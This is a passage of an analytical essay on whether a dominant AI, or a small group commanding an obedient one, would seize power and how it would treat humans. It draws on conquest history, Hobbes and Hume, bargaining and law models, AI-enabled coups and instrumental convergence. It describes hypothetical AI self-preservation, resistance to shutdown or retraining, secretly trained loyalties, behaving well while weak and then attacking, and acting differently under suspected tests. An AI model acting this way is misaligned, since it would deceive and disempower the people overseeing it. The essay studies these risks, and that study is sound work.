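Kokotajlo suspected that experience was one of the Spaniards' biggest advantages, because Pizarro could copy Cortés while Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro. A commenter on the post contrasted this with Japan in the 1850s, which also faced much stronger foreign powers but kept its independence and modernised quickly. The commenter suggested that Japan's leaders were not at the same disadvantage in diplomacy and strategy.

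No AI has practised taking over the world, and people have never had to stop one from trying. Advance warning would probably help people a lot, and a hard takeoff would give them less of it, which is another reason it seems more dangerous than a soft one.

Another comment gives the example of the British East India Company. In 1757 Robert Clive, one of its officers, defeated the ruler of Bengal after persuading the commander of the ruler's army to change sides. The company later gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. This is some evidence against Christiano's doubt that a company could win this kind of contest, although the East India Company had a powerful state behind it.

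The conquests do not show that anyone can gain control that nobody can resist. Cortés became perhaps the richest man in the Americas, but the Spanish crown then limited his power because it found him too popular and wealthy. Portugal lost many of its Asian ports to the Dutch in the following century. Unlike Cortés and Portugal, a singleton would have no higher authority to limit its power and no rival able to take it.

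### Whether intelligence brings power

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. In response to the comparison between apes and humans, he pointed out that brain size had grown much more before humans appeared, without bringing such a gain in power. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them. A superintelligence might likewise be far more intelligent than people without ruling over them.

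He also doubted that a superintelligence could outwit eight billion people who objected to being killed or enslaved. In his view, faster thinking only saves time, because a machine running at a tenth of the speed can do the same things given ten times as long.

MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that saving time is what makes a fast AI dangerous. Minds as fast as the ones Yudkowsky described to Kurzweil would soon be thousands of years ahead of people in their thinking. Someone who travelled a thousand years into the past with their choice of modern knowledge and technology might become immensely rich and powerful. MIRI added that an AI doesn't have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over people, just as humans have one over chimpanzees without being all-powerful.

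The comparison to a time traveller is slightly misleading, because the traveller can bring machines, while an AI that has done a thousand years of thinking has only the designs. The AI is more like a traveller who knows engineering but has no tools, and who must first convince a local ruler to provide workers and metal. MIRI accepts part of this. It says that an AI might have to wait for something like a large particle accelerator before it could make a discovery, which would make the AI easier to monitor.

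Accumulated knowledge matters here, as it does in the comparison with apes. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* argued that intelligence alone does not bring extreme power, since people 20,000 years ago had no farms or factories. Another replied that those people had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. An AI could learn what people know and still not own the farms, factories and other things they had built.

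Davis is therefore right that intelligence does not automatically bring power. But his comparison with elephants is weak, because an elephant cannot use inventions, language or money to control mice. An AI that can do research, run businesses and talk to people already has several ways to turn intelligence into power.

#### Power without control

Even a very powerful party may be unable to make others do what it wants. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, points out that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the political results it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age technology and have violently driven off outsiders who tried to make contact. If a technology gap that large isn't enough for a country to impose its values without unacceptable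 moral harm, he doubts that AI will soon give the United States enough of an advantage to impose its values on China.

This is a good argument against people who want the United States to win an AI race to spread its values peacefully. It is weaker against the old argument about survival. Any modern army could kill everyone on North Sentinel in a day. The islanders are safe because outsiders have little to gain from attacking them and think it would be wrong, so their safety depends on what outsiders want. In Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States also faced limits on what its voters would accept and had to pay and replace human soldiers. An AI with its own machines might not have either limit.

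### When people command the AI

The same advantages could go to a few people whom an AI obeys, rather than to an AI acting for itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country.

One argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed other people. A president who orders an illegal crackdown needs soldiers to carry it out, officials to run the country and technicians to keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the crackdown fails. Once AI can do all of these jobs, the president no longer needs their agreement. AI could therefore remove one of the oldest protections against tyranny even if it always obeyed.

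According to the report, such a coup would be easier if a government replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey its leader personally instead of the law. It would also be easier if someone gave AI systems a secret loyalty that normal testing fails to find. For example, the head of an AI company could have its models trained to serve him while they appeared to serve everyone, then sell them to the armed forces. If those models helped build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on.

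The remaining danger is that the leaders of one project might get exclusive access to AI that is far better than any other at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it before others have anything similar. This is more likely in a hard takeoff, when a lead of a few months gives a bigger advantage.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties. It also recommends giving several groups access to the most powerful systems, so that no single office has sole use of them. Most of these measures have to be in place before the AI is good enough to replace the people who might resist, because afterwards the group in charge could remove the measures.

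A coup in one country would not create a singleton. A group that took over the United States would control roughly a quarter of the world economy and thousands of nuclear weapons, but other nuclear powers could still threaten it. This might make little difference to the country's citizens, who would lose their enforceable rights against the group once nobody inside the country could resist it and nobody outside was willing to help.

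The group would also have to trust its AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it much easier for the AI to take power itself, since the plotters could not easily ask other people to monitor it. If the AI did hand over control, that would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient.

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build superintelligence first, because an AI does not pick up the preferences of whoever is nearest. On this view, a successful coup would leave its human leaders as powerless as everyone else.

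This objection holds only if developers can't make the AI obedient. If they can, the people who give it orders decide how everyone else lives. Even if they can't, the plotters may not find out until they have replaced everyone who could have helped them turn the AI off.

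## Why the treatment of others would depend on the strongest party's disposition

When nobody can resist a dominant AI, or a ruler with an obedient one, everyone else can still plead, argue and appeal to their rights. Premise 4 of the argument is that whether this helps depends on what the dominant party wants. The premise would be false if something else, such as law, trade or fear of someone even stronger, still gave that party a reason to treat others well.

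### Moral rights without enforcement

In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later the US Army drove most of the remaining Cherokee out of the region anyway, and thousands of them died. The Cherokee had a strong moral claim to stay and a court ruling that supported it, but nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the ruling.

People can have enforceable rights without being strong. A baby is helpless, but relatives, neighbors and the police can act against someone who hurts it. They could not protect it from a party that nobody can resist.

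Someone can accept premise 4 and still believe that no amount of power cancels a moral right, because a moral right affects what a dominant party does only if that party cares about it. Some philosophers go further than premise 4 and argue that without rough equality of strength, the weak have no claim to justice.

### Hobbes and Hume

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal by nature, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plan or by joining with others. Nobody is safe without rules, so even the strongest have a reason to accept a ruler who enforces them. Someone invincible would have no such reason. Hobbes saw this, and wrote that irresistible power carries a natural right to rule, which is how he explained God's authority over people.

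David Hume, in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them "gentle usage" but not justice. They could not own property either, because "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". For Hume, rules of justice bind us only because they are useful, and we would have no use for rules that limited how we treated creatures who could never hurt us. As *Hume on Resentment* explains, he thought duties of justice come from conventions among people who are roughly equal.

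Hume thought humans were already in this position with animals. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood just as far above them, and that they threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". He also wrote that men in many countries kept women in something like slavery, but he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning some of the men over. That only works when the stronger side is a group. A company with an obedient AI is still a group, but a single AI acting for itself has no members to win over.

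After a hard takeoff, humans could be in the position of Hume's creatures. On his theory, they would still have a claim to gentle treatment, but their only protection would be the dominant party's compassion and kindness. The Europeans in his example presumably had some compassion and kindness, but these did little to protect the Indians.

### Gauthier and Nussbaum

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier turned Hobbes's idea into a theory of rational bargaining, in which people accept limits on pursuing their own interests because they gain when others accept the same limits. Gauthier argued that people benefit from being sincere about this, since others can often tell who is sincere and will refuse to deal with anyone else. But he accepted that when two parties are very unequal, the stronger may gain most by coercing the weaker, and would then have no reason under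 his theory to stop. He also accepted that animals and some people with severe disabilities fall outside a morality that depends on mutual benefit.

An AI might make a Gauthier-style bargain while it was still weak, promising to treat people well later if they didn't shut it down. It could have good reasons to mean the promise, but people would have good reasons to accept it only if they could tell the AI was sincere.

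Martha Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories of this kind confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. Someone with a severe mental disability may be unable to bargain or contribute to the economy, but mistreating them is still unjust, because their dignity doesn't depend on being useful. She made a similar case for animals.

Nussbaum's objection is convincing as an account of who has moral rights, since few people would accept that someone loses every claim to justice by becoming helpless. But the objection gives a dominant party no reason to behave well unless that party already cares about justice. Gauthier and Nussbaum might disagree about whether a superintelligence that enslaved humanity was acting unjustly, but neither of their theories would prevent the enslavement.

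### When self-interest is enough

We can write the dominant party's choice as an inequality. It does better by leaving others alone when

T + wH > S − c

T is what the strongest party gains by trading with the others, S is the value of what it could seize, and c is what it would lose in the conflict. H is the harm seizure would do to the others, and w is the weight the strongest party gives to that harm. w is 0 if it doesn't care about them at all and 1 if it cares about their losses as much as its own.

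Suppose T is 10, S is 30 and c is 50. Seizure would leave the stronger party 20 worse off, while trade would leave it 10 better off, so self-interest alone would lead it to trade. If H is 100, even a party that mildly enjoyed hurting others would trade, as long as w stayed above −0.3.

If T is 1 and c is only 0.1, seizure brings in 29.9 and trade 1, so the stronger party leaves others alone only if w is above about 0.29. The numbers in the table are invented.

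| The weaker side | T | S | c | H | w must be above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can fight back effectively | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | −0.30 |
| can do serious damage | 5 | 30 | 15 | 100 | 0.10 |
| is almost helpless | 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.29 |
| is helpless and has nothing to sell | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the outcome depends only on how much the stronger party could gain, how much the others would lose, and how much the stronger party cares about them. This is the situation premise 4 describes.

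An AI's good behavior in the first row is poor evidence of how it would behave in the last row. With T at 10 and S at 30, a completely selfish AI would leave others alone until c fell below 20. Before that, it might look just like an AI that cared about them.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives almost the same condition in words, but without w. Powerful creatures would take people's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, was more than the value of anything those people might produce with it. But this describes one powerful AI dealing with one person, and the outcome may differ when there are many of each.

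### Law and property

Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that people should care less about what AIs want and more about whether AIs and humans share a law that keeps the peace. Someone choosing a country to retire in wants low prices and protection from theft, and doesn't much mind what the locals value. Hanson thinks people living among far more capable AIs would be like these retirees, with few skills to sell but property to live on. If the AIs also used that law among themselves, he thinks humans could be comfortable for a long time.

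*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how law might protect humans even if they were very weak. A large group agrees in advance to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Suppose 100 AIs each have 0.99 percent of the world's power, and all humans together have the other 1 percent. An AI that robbed the humans would face 99 other AIs with 98 percent of the power. It would need 50 accomplices to get a majority, and any AI it approached might report the plot. The accomplices would also have to worry about being the next victims.

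The strength of the humans hardly matters in this example, so law could in principle survive an enormous gap in power between humans and AIs, but not a large gap between the strongest AI and all the others, because an AI with 51 percent of the power is a majority by itself. Law could also break down sooner, because three AIs with half the power between them would find it much easier to conspire than thousands of weaker ones.

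Even without a dominant party, law may fail to protect victims who are easily distinguished from everyone else. If the AIs robbed the humans, they might all expect the robbery to stop there. When the army removed the Cherokee, white Americans likewise had little reason to fear that it would take their farms next, because the distinction between the two groups was clear to everyone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends having many kinds of AI, and mixtures of human and AI, under a single legal system.

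Human retirees are also protected because young people expect to be old one day. No AI expects to become human, but an AI may expect newer AIs to overtake it, which would give it a reason to defend the property of those who can no longer compete. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than trying to prove that no later AI will ever have bad values. A commenter replied that property is just a social convention.

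An AI that expected to stay in control forever would have no reason to protect those who had become obsolete. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* similarly argued that Hanson's plan could work with many competing AIs but not under a singleton. Hanson considers such a singleton very unlikely, so his confidence in law depends heavily on his rejection of premise 2.

Even if law worked, people might want more from AI. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* replies to Hanson that having an AI that wants what is good for you would in principle be far better than trading with one that wants something else.

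### Trade with a stronger party

Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives an example in which Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Each country wants 30 of each. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps some of its buns for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

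Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects the weaker country. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, and seizing Sylvania's farms might save it far more. Comparative advantage can make T greater than zero, but it protects Sylvania only if T is also greater than S − c. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

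Another of his examples is horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, are more hopeful in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They think human labor could stay valuable to AIs long after AIs are better at every task, depending on what the AIs are short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, freeing its chips for more valuable work. But keeping people alive takes energy, though not advanced chips, so an AI short of energy would rather do the work itself than feed them.

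An AI competing with people for energy could eventually want their cropland for solar panels. The world has about 0.17 hectares of cropland per person. By a rough estimate, panels covering that area and turning a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would produce about 70 kilowatts on average, enough for 70 one-kilowatt chips. The AI would probably fill the deserts with panels first. But once it ran out of better places, using the cropland to feed people would be worthwhile to it only if each person were more useful to it than 70 chips.

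Comparative advantage is also a better argument for survival than for rights. A farmer benefits from a horse's work without paying it a wage, and an AI that needed human labor might force people to work.

#### Ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to a comparison sometimes made by people who doubt that AIs would trade with us. Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, rather than because they are weak or useless, whereas AIs will be able to talk to us. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, look for leaks or chase other insects off crops, but we can't force them to. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, much less than a human cleaner costs.

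Grace is probably right about ants, but being able to talk isn't much protection by itself, since slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved. She also accepts that at some point AIs will probably be able to do everything humans can, whereas ants can do many things that we can't.

She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way. But a selfish party would give no more in return than it would spend on removing the creature by force. In the table, that limit is 0.1 for the almost helpless side.

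#### A little sunlight

Another hope is that a superintelligence would have so many resources that it wouldn't bother to take ours. Hume observed that nobody claims air and water as property where there is plenty for everyone, and the Solar System is very large.

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to the argument that an AI would spare Earth because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay unless he wants to. Nor would it be enough for some AIs to be satisfied with less sunlight, because Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious AIs, which are more profitable.

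He is right that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous, but a richer AI needs to care far less about others to spare them. Suppose that, before applying the weight w, it valued everyone on Earth at a millionth of the Sun's output. It would then leave the gap open if w was above 0.00045. If w was 0, and it had nothing to gain from trade and nothing to fear, it would close the gap however rich it was.

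Trade can continue despite almost any gap in ability as long as taking things by force remains hard. Once it becomes easy, trade protects people only while their work is worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use.

### Mutual rights for humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They start from a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack, which means trying to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it.

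| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

A law against switching AIs off wouldn't reliably solve this. Humans would still make the AIs work for them, and the AIs would obey only if they got more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans would want more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, because whatever it gave the AIs would come out of the humans' share.

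Contracts create new value. In the model, each round of trade gives each side 3, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. A treaty against attacking would be useless by itself, because the victim would have no court left to sue in. But courts can enforce a small deal, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time.

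Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence comes from humans, who have to live with their neighbors and generally feel some sympathy for them. It may have little bearing on an AI that doesn't need neighbors or peace with them.

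#### What the model leaves out

Salib and Goldstein ignore impatience and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth 1 percent less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 300, compared with 5,000 from an attack. If each round is worth 0.05 percent less, the total value of trade matches that of an attack after about 3,600 rounds.

In the model, the proceeds of an attack are also a fixed sum. A successful attacker gets 2,000 more than if both sides had left each other alone. If resources earned 1 percent a round, that 2,000 would bring in 20 a round, far more than the 3 from trade.

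Peace isn't guaranteed even on the model's own assumptions. If one side is sure that the other will attack, it does better by attacking too. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by showing that humans intended to trade.

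#### How large a gap mutual rights can bear

A stronger party may still prefer a deal if war would be destructive. In one example, war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any deal that gave each of them more than that. The table extends this example to sides with unequal chances of winning.

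| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed | AI's expected share from war | Most it would let humans keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Humans could try to ensure that an AI would still lose a lot by going to war with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would probably hurt AIs more than people. The system would deter an AI only if the AI couldn't disable it first.

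They intend their proposal for AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are within a wide margin of human level. If an AI could easily defeat humanity and had nothing to gain from trade, they write, giving it rights would make no difference because "we are dead either way." They also concede that a moderately powerful AI might use its rights to get rich and become unbeatable. To prevent this, they suggest banning AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and imposing severe penalties for violations.

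The plan would be least likely to work in a hard takeoff. In the model, cooperation depends on having no fixed last round. An AI that expects to be unbeatable in three months knows roughly when trade will stop being useful to it, so it could trade peacefully until then and attack afterwards. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, and the AI would know that too.

### Fear of someone stronger

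Even an AI that controlled the Earth could not be sure that nobody stronger existed. It might be in a simulation whose operators were watching how it behaved, a possibility Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence*. It might one day meet an older alien civilisation that would judge it by how it had treated humans. Or its apparent chance to seize power might be a test run by developers who could still shut it down.

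Fears like these raise c. In the earlier example of the almost helpless side, T is 1, S is 30 and c is 0.1. A completely selfish AI would leave others alone there if it expected an additional penalty of more than 28.9. If it had 1,000 to lose, a 3 percent chance of losing everything would be enough.

This restraint could hold however much stronger the AI was than everyone on Earth, because it doesn't depend on their strength. It depends on what the AI thinks the unseen party wants. The operators of a simulation might reward kindness, but they might also reward ambition or not care about either. If the AI thought it was as likely to be punished for sparing humans as for harming them, and just as severely, the prospect of punishment would give it no reason to spare them.

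An AI's fear that it is being tested has the firmest basis, because developers do stage situations to see what their systems will do. That fear would last only until the AI could reliably tell a test from a real opportunity.

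## What disposition a dominant AI would have

Premise 5 of the argument is that a dominant AI is not guaranteed to have a benign disposition. This would be false if intelligence always brought good values, or if training reliably produced them.

### The orthogonality thesis

The main reason to doubt that intelligence brings good values is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claimed that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

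He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could be superintelligent in this sense and have no goal except to calculate digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

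The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so an AI with strange goals could still be very unlikely. Bostrom added that an AI with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. That guess looks weaker now, because language models learn from human writing and nobody writes their goals by hand.

### Instrumental convergence

We may be able to predict some of what an AI will do without knowing its ultimate goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

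Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five, which would help the AI that wants digits of pi in these ways:

- **Self-preservation.** It can't calculate anything if someone switches it off.
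- **Keeping its goal.** If someone gave it a different goal, its future self would stop calculating.
- **Greater intelligence.** It might find a faster method.
- **Better technology.** Faster chips produce more digits.
- **More resources.** So do more chips and more energy.

This AI would have no ill will towards anyone. But people use land and energy that it could use for calculation, and they might try to switch it off. While they can stop it, its best plan may be to cooperate with them. Bostrom pointed out that if it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had stayed the same.

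A modest goal might not be much safer. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. A kind-sounding goal might not help either. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) repeats Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that is told to keep people safe and happy, and seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

### A model of an indifferent agent

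Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions require resources while others produce them. The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

Each term depends only on how its region ends up. The agent is indifferent to a region if its term has the same value however the region ends up.

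An agent may have a use for the region where humans live even if it is indifferent to what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action in such a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields more resources than it uses, as when solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. They proved that if the surplus would let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy involves extracting resources from the humans' region.

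Another of their theorems covers an agent that cares slightly. Let u be the best result it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, b the result it can get with them, and Δ the most that the state of the region could matter to it. The agent still extracts resources whenever

b > u + Δ

One illustration of the model is a universe made of bits, in which an agent's goal is to make as many bits as possible 1. Burning a bit destroys it but yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit.

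Suppose the agent's own region contains four 0s and the humans' region contains four 1s. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s, so u is 2. If it burns the humans' bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s, so b is 4. If it values a 1 in the humans' region at v times a 1 in its own, Δ is 4v, so it burns everything the humans have if v is below one half.

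An agent that cares more about the region doesn't necessarily help the people in it. Suppose their bits are 1, 0, 1, 0 and they like them that way. An agent with v at 0.9 would leave the two 1s but burn both 0s, because it cares about having 1s there, not about what the people want.

#### What the model assumes

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent always finds the best possible plan, which requires it to know practically everything. Its goal never changes. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and the agent stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent switching it off only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a real AI would have to rely on approximations, and that their model can't be used to predict when such an AI would start to behave this way.

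They also assume that the agent gains more by taking the resources than it uses up in taking them. By their figures, a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it contain about 100 million joules. Burning the entire biosphere would yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. The humans in the model are still not safe, since an indifferent agent will take any net gain, however small.

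The theorems are simple, and their conclusion follows almost directly from their premises. They are useful because they show which premises to dispute: that a dominant AI would be a maximizer, and that it would care too little about people.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in different senses. His claim that a superintelligence would become good at research and persuasion requires a broad sense that covers nearly all human mental abilities. But these abilities include thinking about moral dilemmas and questioning one's own goals. According to the essay, an agent that did both very well would be extraordinarily unlikely to keep believing that its only reason to act was to fill the universe with paperclips.

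In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motivation to act on them. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already had. An AI that aimed to make paperclips would have reason to keep that goal, because giving it up would lead to fewer paperclips.

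People do change their final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, but who doesn't yet care about it or even like children. Dung suggests that the right comparison may be with basic drives such as breathing, which people don't revise. This seems weak, because people revise many goals that matter deeply to them. He also replies, more convincingly, that training may fix an AI's goals through a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of humans.

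The mathematician Olle Häggström raised a more technical objection, which combines three philosophical views. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would presumably know them too. If it is also true that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it (moral internalism), the superintelligence would be motivated to act on those truths. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards objective moral truths and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

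Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. It doesn't rule out a superintelligence that tells everyone killing is wrong and then kills them. It implies only that such an AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well: it might benefit from doing so, keep a kind disposition it formed while kindness was useful, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge all three insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for them. The first fails once people can no longer reward or punish the AI. The other two require the AI's goals to change, which it would usually try to prevent in order to achieve its present goals.

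*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) responds to a talk by Fox on the subject. Cannon objected that humans, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals whose influence depends on the situation, and he doubted that a mind too rigid to adjust its goals would be superintelligent. When Fox used horses to show how people treat creatures that can't punish them, Cannon pointed to the growing influence of the animal rights movement.

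That movement shows that the powerful sometimes come to care about the weak without being forced to. But humans still kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* suggests that higher intelligence has not made people treat animals better, but that greater wealth has, slightly. The finding about wealth is slightly encouraging, because a superintelligence would probably be very rich.

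The defenders of orthogonality show that good values don't follow automatically from intelligence, but not that bad values are likely. Dung himself leaves open whether an AI could be trained towards any goal whatsoever and still learn to solve a wide range of real-world problems. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world may depend on each other. If he is right, the most capable AIs might usually have decent values, though exceptions would be possible.

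### Whether goals lead to seeking power

Some final goals would work against gaining power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives two examples: using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. Such goals are rare, but other objections apply more widely.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposed that an agent's desires were chosen at random and looked for kinds of action that rationality would still favor. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later. He found none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly at best.

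For example, suppose an AI ranks four outcomes at random. One action leads straight to the first outcome, and another lets the AI choose among the other three later. Its favorite outcome is among those three 75 percent of the time, so it will usually take the action that keeps more options open. But keeping options open might not require taking anything from anyone.

Thorstad similarly distinguishes the claim that an AI would have some use for power from the claim that it would seek enough to disempower humanity. Most people could use more money, but very few rob banks. The comparison is imperfect because bank robbers usually get caught, and a dominant AI would not. Still, anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that the AI's desire for resources would outweigh everything else it cared about, including any rules it had learned to follow.

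Bostrom can reply that he was mainly concerned with an AI that has no rivals and whose goals have no natural limit. Such an AI would gain by taking almost anything it could reach. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections are therefore weaker against the claim that this kind of AI would seek power than against the claim that any advanced AI would. They leave it uncertain whether a real AI would have such goals.

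### Whether slight concern would be enough

Soares, who co-authored the 2016 model, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. It might use the Sun's energy for itself, and the Earth would freeze. It might also take the biosphere, since it wouldn't have to choose between the two. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thought that killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

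Christiano replied in the comments that the important question was how much the AI would lose by sparing people. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month, and that it would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. By a rough calculation, if the resources it could reach became unavailable at a steady rate over ten billion years, it would lose about one part in 120 billion from a month's delay, which is within his range.

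With so little at stake for the AI, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it let humans survive. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would gladly spend more than that on many things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in.

He still thought that an AI takeover would have about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. The AI might have hostile preferences, or it might be too impatient to wait a month. Weaker AIs might carry out threats during a takeover because they had no safer way to win. He worried most about a war between AIs, in which one that delayed by a few days could lose a large share of everything. Another commenter roughly estimated that a takeover by a misaligned AI would have a 50 percent chance of killing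 more than 99 percent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. This commenter later thought both outcomes notably less likely.

War between AIs would be less of a danger in the most extreme hard takeoff, because a single AI would have no rivals to race against. Soares expected one AI to win quickly and decisively, so he gave little weight to long fights over resources. On Christiano's assumptions, the absence of such fights would make human survival more likely, provided the winner cared about people at all.

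#### What the concern would be for

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would save the actual humans. The AI might prefer a modified copy of humanity, just as people who wanted to preserve nature might also redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. He thought that making an AI care about people in the right way, even slightly, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

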